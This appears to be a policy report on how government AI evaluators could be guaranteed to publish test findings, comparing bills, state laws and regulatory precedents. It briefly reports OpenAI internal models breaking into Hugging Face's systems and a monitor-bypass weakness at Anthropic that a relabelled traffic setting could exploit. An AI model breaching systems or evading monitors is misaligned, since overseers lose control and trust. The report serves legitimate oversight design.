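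Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the proposal line by line. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argued that an evaluator who can't withhold permission doesn't really control whether a model is released. The test works more like a government red team attached to a disclosure requirement. Disclosure also can't prevent a catastrophe if the developer releases the model despite a warning. Khan contrasted the proposal with a framework that Anthropic published eight days after it, under which the government could block a model that failed its tests.

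Khan's other main objection is about deadlines. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could launch without penalty if CAISI didn't finish its evaluation in time, so the rule would be weaker when the centre was busy. Khan suggested a limited extension instead. An unfinished test may also produce no findings to publish. OpenAI's list of acceptable reasons for a late evaluation ends with "other constraints". Unless a law defined that phrase narrowly, a developer might benefit from being slow to give the testers what they need.

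Khan objected that developers would also decide what to withhold from the separate safety reports they would write about themselves. Khan wanted someone to rule on contested redactions and a regulator to hold the full text. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, would give the Under Secretary the full text of these reports, but its review of contested redactions covers only the auditors' reports.

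Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* was more favourable. It said the proposal exceeded expectations, but warned that the details of implementation matter a lot.

### State laws, and what federal law might displace

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws, which put the duty to publish on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published safety framework. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

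None of these laws requires CAISI to publish a test, and a state couldn't order a federal agency to do so. A CAISI result might still become public indirectly in California. If a developer used the government's test in its own risk assessment, its summary of that assessment should cover the result, but the developer would write the summary and could redact it.

Federal law could remove even this route. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose the results of catastrophic risk tests. The Great American AI Act would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that civil society groups, safety advocates and labour groups criticised that provision. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. A single national rule would spare developers from writing several versions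 of the same report, but Khan worries that Congress could override state laws years before the federal tests and auditors are ready.

### The proposals compared

| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | S. 2938 | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or audits | CAISI, under a new name | CAISI and licensed private auditors | Licensed private auditors, and the Commerce Department before some emergency orders | Energy Department | CAISI |
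| Compulsory access | No | For private auditors only | For private auditors only | Yes | Yes, for the most capable models |
| Who receives the results | The centre's director | CAISI | The Under Secretary and the developer, simultaneously | The developer, with a summary for Congress | CAISI and the developer |
| What someone must publish | No test results, though the director may publish them | Developers' own risk reports, and CAISI's aggregate audit findings | Developers' own risk reports, auditors' regular reports within 30 days, and final emergency orders | Nothing | CAISI's findings, which the developer discloses |
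| Who may redact or withhold | The director, and the developer by refusing consent | The developer for its own reports, the director for aggregate findings | The developer, subject to government review of cuts to auditors' regular reports, and the Secretary for orders | No rule, but the tests are classified | No rule for CAISI's findings |
| Penalty for developers | None | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | At least $1 million a day | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount |

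## What a publication guarantee for AI evaluators would have to say

Under the bills before Congress, a government evaluator could still keep an ordinary score of 7 out of 10 to itself. The older reporting regimes contain most of what a stronger rule would need, but no single one contains all of it.

### How the existing arrangements compare

| Case | Who may block a finding | Who may redact | On what grounds | Time limit for publication | Who settles a dispute | Compelled access |
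|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The administration, and perhaps developers under unpublished agreements | Unknown | Unknown | None | Nobody, apart from courts in records cases | No |
| UK AISI | The minister, and perhaps developers under unpublished agreements | The institute or the minister | No public list | None | Nobody, apart from the Information Commissioner, tribunals and courts in records cases | No |
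| EU AI Office | The Commission | The Commission | Business secrets, investigations, public security | None | EU courts | Yes, though perhaps not before launch |
| Private evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic for new evaluators, and OpenAI for Transluce's results on internal models | The developer | Any non-public information (METR at Anthropic), or confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings (Apollo at OpenAI) | Varies, and OpenAI may ask for a delay | Anthropic itself, or OpenAI's executives and safety committee | No |
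| Federal Reserve stress tests | Nobody, lawfully | The Fed | It decides what the summary includes | 30 June each year | The Fed, for capital requirements | Yes |
| NTSB | Nobody, lawfully, once the Board investigates | The Board | Cockpit audio, and business information that safety doesn't require it to release | None, but the Board must explain delays beyond two years | The Board | Yes |
| Australian audit office | The Attorney-General, for particular passages | The Auditor-General and the Attorney-General | Six listed reasons, including security and unfair commercial harm | None for the report, 28 days for comments | The Attorney-General, subject to court review | Yes |
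| CPSC | A federal judge if the agency skipped required steps, and sometimes the company for its own hazard reports | The agency | Trade secrets and companies' hazard reports | No deadline, and normally a wait of at least 15 days | A federal judge | Yes |

The power to demand evidence doesn't guarantee publication. The European Commission can compel a test and keep the result private, while METR needed Anthropic's consent and still published its conclusions. Only the Federal Reserve has both the power to compel access and a fixed publication date.

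A list of permitted grounds isn't enough either. Australia had such a list in 2018, but the minister who applied it to the Hawkei report belonged to the government that had bought the vehicles. In all eight cases, the only people outside both the company and the government who can rule on a disputed passage are judges and, for British records requests, the Information Commissioner and tribunals.

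### A date, a comment period and a printed reply

The first term would require the evaluator to publish a report on every test it completes. The report would be due 21 days after the developer receives a draft or on the day the model goes on sale, whichever is later. The evaluator would have to send the draft within 14 days of the last test, so that nobody could postpone publication by leaving the draft unfinished.

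The duty and the idea of a fixed date come from the Federal Reserve. The numbers of days are inferred from how quickly developers replace their models.

A developer that never releases a model has a fair claim to secrecy about it. The evaluator could list the test in a public register without the model's name and send the full report to a legislative committee. This is a real concession, because a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's internal models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

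None of the cases has such a register, but one would be useful even for released models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) counts 30 models that the UK institute assessed between 2023 and 2025. The reports the institute published in that period name only a handful of its partners' models.

The developer would get ten days to comment on the draft. Audit offices allow about a month, but a shorter period can work. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent the four companies a draft one week ahead, "explicitly as a notice rather than a request for approval", and still made minor corrections.

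The evaluator would print the developer's reply, as CPSC and the Australian audit office do. It would also have to list every significant change it made because of the developer's comments and give the reason, as the American rule requires of GAO.

### What the developer may ask the evaluator to cut

Amodei has proposed letting a company redact security-sensitive, legally privileged and commercially sensitive material, and other parties' confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar limits. The weak point is "commercially sensitive", because a bad score is commercially sensitive almost by definition. A closed list for a government evaluator could be narrower:

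1. details that would materially help someone carry out an attack or build a weapon
2. trade secrets about how the developer made the model or its safeguards, such as code, weights and training methods
3. personal information, and confidential information that belongs to a third party
4. test questions that the evaluator still uses.

The first three grounds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, and the fourth follows the hearing-aid ruling, which let the Veterans Administration keep its scoring formula secret. After a model's launch, none of the four would justify withholding its name, its score, the test conditions or the evaluator's conclusion. This limit is an inference from the Hawkei case, where the minister cut a sentence from the auditors' overall conclusion.

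The developer could ask to delay publication of the score by up to 30 days if it was fixing a weakness that the score would expose. The EU's Code of Practice similarly limits such delays for independent researchers to 30 business days, with exceptions.

The evaluator would mark every cut where it occurred, as the Australian auditors did with their grey squares. It would also give the ground for each cut and state whether the missing text affected its conclusions, as METR does. A general notice at the top of a report is not enough. METR acknowledges that "a number of interesting pieces of color" supporting key claims were cut from its *Frontier Risk Report* without a specific note to readers. Each cut may have been minor, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing where the gaps are.

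Cuts would also expire after 90 days unless the evaluator renewed them with a new reason. None of the eight cases has this rule. The rule would suit AI because a weakness that is dangerous to describe may no longer exist three months later.

### Who settles a dispute over a passage

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes an impartial arbitration authority that would make final, legally binding rulings on what information a company must give its evaluator. A separate panel of experts would examine contested findings, an idea adapted from the British financial regulator's power to require an independent review of a firm.

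A publication guarantee could extend their proposal by using the same kind of arbitrator for redactions. One reviewer with a security clearance would have five days to rule on each contested passage, and the rest of the report would come out on time regardless. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the report would omit passages contested on safety grounds for up to 30 days and include any other contested passages. Without this default, the developer could gain simply by prolonging the dispute, as a manufacturer can under CPSC's rules.

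The two sides should not choose the reviewer for each case. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse assign private auditors to developers, to reduce conflicts of interest. Assigning reviewers by rota would apply the same principle.

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a US president could probably fire a government reviewer. It would be safer to name a private arbitrator in the access agreement and allow appeals to a federal judge.

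### A full version for legislators, and access to the next model

On publication day, a legislative committee would receive the full report, the draft that the developer saw and every request for a cut. Congressional committees already have a similar right to CPSC's information. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving an oversight body the full record and the public a shorter statement. Including the draft is this report's inference. Legislators could use the draft to check the evaluator's own list of changes.

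The last term would stop a developer from punishing a harsh report by reducing access to its next model. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer can't restrict access after a worrying finding. A government evaluator needs protection for longer than one review, so its agreement could cover every major model for three years, with the same lead time and tools each time.

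The developer's motive for reducing access would be hard to prove, so the agreement could instead require the developer to give written reasons for any reduction and let the evaluator publish them. The closest precedent is the commitment in the EU Code not to retaliate against independent researchers, so extending it to government evaluators is an inference.

The evaluator should also be free to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this should count as a valid finding, because otherwise companies could game an assessment by withholding information. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its algorithmic system. The agency failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely data, which impeded their audits.

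### What a contract can do, and what needs a statute

An access agreement can bind the developer, rule out a veto, set the comment period and name the arbitrator. In the United States it should be an enforceable contract, which the 2024 memoranda apparently were not. It should also give notice that the government will publish the results, and rule out the five years of secrecy that a cooperative research agreement can allow.

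An agreement with a developer can't protect the evaluator from its own minister or president. The government could promise in the contract to publish, but it would owe that promise to the developer, and a developer with a bad score has no reason to sue a government for keeping the score secret. The two sides could expressly give an outsider the right to enforce the promise, but both would have to want that, and they could agree to amend the contract later.

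| Term | Basis | What a contract achieves | What needs a statute | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication by a fixed date | Federal Reserve, with the 21 days inferred | Removes the developer's veto | Binding the minister or president | Anyone who requests an overdue report, in court |
| Comment period and printed reply | Audit offices and CPSC, with the ten days inferred | Gives the developer both rights | The same rights where no contract exists | The developer |
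| List of changes | GAO | Gets the developer's agreement to disclosure | Making the list compulsory for officials | The legislative committee, by comparing drafts |
| Closed list of grounds | FRONTIER Act and Amodei's proposal, with the protection for scores inferred | Limits the developer's cuts | Limiting ministers' cuts, and clear authority to publish under the Trade Secrets Act | The reviewer, then a court |
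| Marked gaps with reasons | Australian audit office and METR, with the expiry date inferred | Covers cuts the developer requested | Covering cuts the government ordered | The reviewer and the committee |
| Neutral reviewer | Kalkar and colleagues, with the use for redactions inferred | Settles disputes with the developer | Settling disputes with a minister | A court, if a party ignores the ruling |
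| Full version for a committee | CPSC | Gets the developer's consent | Giving the committee a right to the report | The committee |
| No retaliation through access | EU Code, with the extension to governments inferred | Protects access until the contract ends | Compelling access afterwards | The evaluator, in court or by publishing the refusal |

The statute should give everyone a right to request an overdue report and to sue if the evaluator refuses. American courts already treat a refused FOIA request as an injury that lets the requester sue, so this would avoid much of the argument over who can bring a case. In Britain, a court can order a minister to perform a statutory duty if someone with a sufficient interest asks. The EU would have to amend the AI Act to create such a duty.

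Even a good statute would leave the government some ways to avoid publication. A president could classify the score, and American judges rarely second-guess classification decisions. The law could at least require the evaluator to inform the committee within a few days and tell the public that a classified result exists. A government could also cut the evaluator's budget or tell it not to test a particular model. Tests prevented in this way would not appear in the register, which would cover completed tests.

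### The 7-of-10 finding under these terms

Suppose again that the model that scored 7 of 10 is due to launch on 1 June. The developer wants to remove the exact commands the model used to break in, because attackers could copy them. It also wants to replace "7 of 10" with "some tasks", because the number is commercially sensitive.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 May | The last test ends. The register lists a completed test of an unnamed model. |
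| 11 May | The evaluator sends the developer a draft. |
| 21 May | The developer replies that the test network had no human defenders, and requests the two cuts. |
| 24 May | The evaluator agrees to remove the commands. It refuses to remove the score, because lost sales are not on the list of grounds. |
| 26 May | The developer takes the second request to the reviewer. |
| 31 May | The reviewer rules that the score reveals no trade secret and would not help anyone carry out an attack. |
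| 1 June | The model goes on sale. The evaluator publishes its name, the score, the developer's reply and a marked gap where the commands were. The committee gets the full version. |
| 30 August | The evaluator restores the commands or renews the cut with a fresh reason. |

The timetable works because testing ended a month before launch. If the developer handed over the model so late that the draft was not ready until 1 June, the report would come out on 22 June, after three weeks of sales. Customers could see from the register on launch day that a report was due, but they couldn't see the score. To prevent this, an agreement could require access at least six weeks before launch.

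Now suppose that on 31 May a minister orders the evaluator to say nothing. If the guarantee is only in the contract, officials will probably obey, and the developer will be happy not to enforce it. A statute would make the order unlawful. A journalist could request the report on 2 June and go to court if the evaluator refused. The case might take months, but the head of the evaluator would also have to explain to a committee why the office had broken the law.

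### Details that help attackers or rival states

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reports are more likely than summaries to expose vulnerabilities. The first redaction ground and the 30-day delay address most of this risk. Thirty days should often be enough to fix a vulnerability. In METR's first embedded assessment, Anthropic fixed one gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR identified it. Deeper weaknesses in a model may take far longer to fix.

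An evaluator can also describe a weakness usefully without giving full instructions. METR reported that one of Anthropic's monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitor. Other developers can use that description to check their own labels.

Hurel and colleagues, in a Google-supported project, list seven security risks of letting private evaluators examine advanced models. Most of them, such as model theft and stolen credentials, come from the access itself and would exist even if the evaluator published nothing. Governments and developers should control those risks with secure computers and limits on copying.

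A high score could show foreign spies which model to steal, and the terms can't prevent that. But developers already advertise their models' abilities, so an official score will often add little to what spies know. If it would add a lot, the government can classify the score and accept that the public will know it did.

### Early results that turn out to be wrong

Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training simply taught a model to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks. Some published findings on these questions will be wrong. The intrusion score is more reliable because it records what happened in ten specific tasks, though people may still draw the wrong conclusion about real networks from it.

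The comment period would catch errors the developer can recognise, such as test answers that leaked into the training data. For other errors, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions the evaluator tested. They also want evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question, and to retest after the developer makes corrections. The evaluator could then publish the new score next to the old one. If the original score was wrong, CPSC's rule on retractions would require a correction as prominent as the mistake.

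Cotra treats the immaturity of the science as a reason to publish more of the evidence, so that other researchers can find the mistakes. That argument is persuasive when outsiders can examine the method. But a small developer could still lose customers in the two weeks before a correction, so the comment period should come before publication, even though this delays the findings.

### Blander reports

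If officials know that journalists and the developer's lawyers will read a report, they may write more cautiously than they would in a private memo. METR has described a similar effect on its *Frontier Risk Report*. The report depended on good relations with four companies, and METR says this affected the project's design and smaller judgements. METR let companies leave the project silently and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim, though each time this may have been a reasonable editorial decision.

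METR attributed these choices to its need for good working relationships, so secrecy would not have removed the pressure. The bar on retaliation addresses that pressure directly. Legal risk also makes evaluators cautious. Charnock and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor", a promise that the developer won't sue evaluators over good-faith work within the agreed scope. A government could put the same promise in its access agreements.

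It would also help to require the evaluator to publish the number of tasks, the number the model completed, the safeguards in place and the time available for testing. An official can soften an adjective much more easily than a figure like "7 of 10". The full version given to legislators could contain franker speculation about causes, but its conclusion would have to use the same words as the public one. Otherwise, customers might be reassured about a model that legislators had been warned about.

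None of these rules would make a timid evaluator choose a hard test. The UK institute already writes a test plan before it receives a model. If it filed that plan with the committee in advance, legislators could see whether it later dropped the most revealing part. They would still need expert advice to recognise a plan that was too easy from the start.

### Developers that refuse or narrow access

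Developers may respond to a strict duty to publish by refusing to take part. Charnock and colleagues expect detailed public reports to make some companies less willing to volunteer, and think companies could also be deterred by the possibility that evaluators will report serious concerns to a government. Developers can also limit evaluators' access without refusing it entirely, as NPR reports OpenAI did in its pilot.

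OpenAI's pilot is weak evidence against a publication duty, because the company narrowed access even though it had kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays. The pilot does show how easily a company can scale back access it offers voluntarily. Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI for falling short of its promise but was glad the pilot was happening at all "when no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything".

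One compromise is an exit clause. Charnock and colleagues describe a version that lets the developer block the findings but still requires disclosure of the review's purpose and dates. They warn that it would let developers keep adverse findings from the public. Still, a visible veto is better than a secret one, because if most developers let the evaluator publish and one doesn't, customers can reasonably suspect that the one that refused had a bad result. This pressure to allow publication would be much weaker if every developer used the clause.

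Governments can also give developers more reason to volunteer. A government could require a published evaluation before it signs a contract for an AI system, which would influence developers that want to sell to governments. The requirement would have little effect on a developer that sells mainly to consumers, or on one whose model the government needs more than the developer needs the sale.

The objection stands as long as access is voluntary. The guarantee can protect a finding once the evaluator has it, and the register and written explanations can make a refusal embarrassing. But if the developer in the example accepts the embarrassment and refuses, the evaluator can't run the ten tasks and has no score to publish. Only a law that compels access before launch, with penalties large enough to matter to the developer, would solve that problem.
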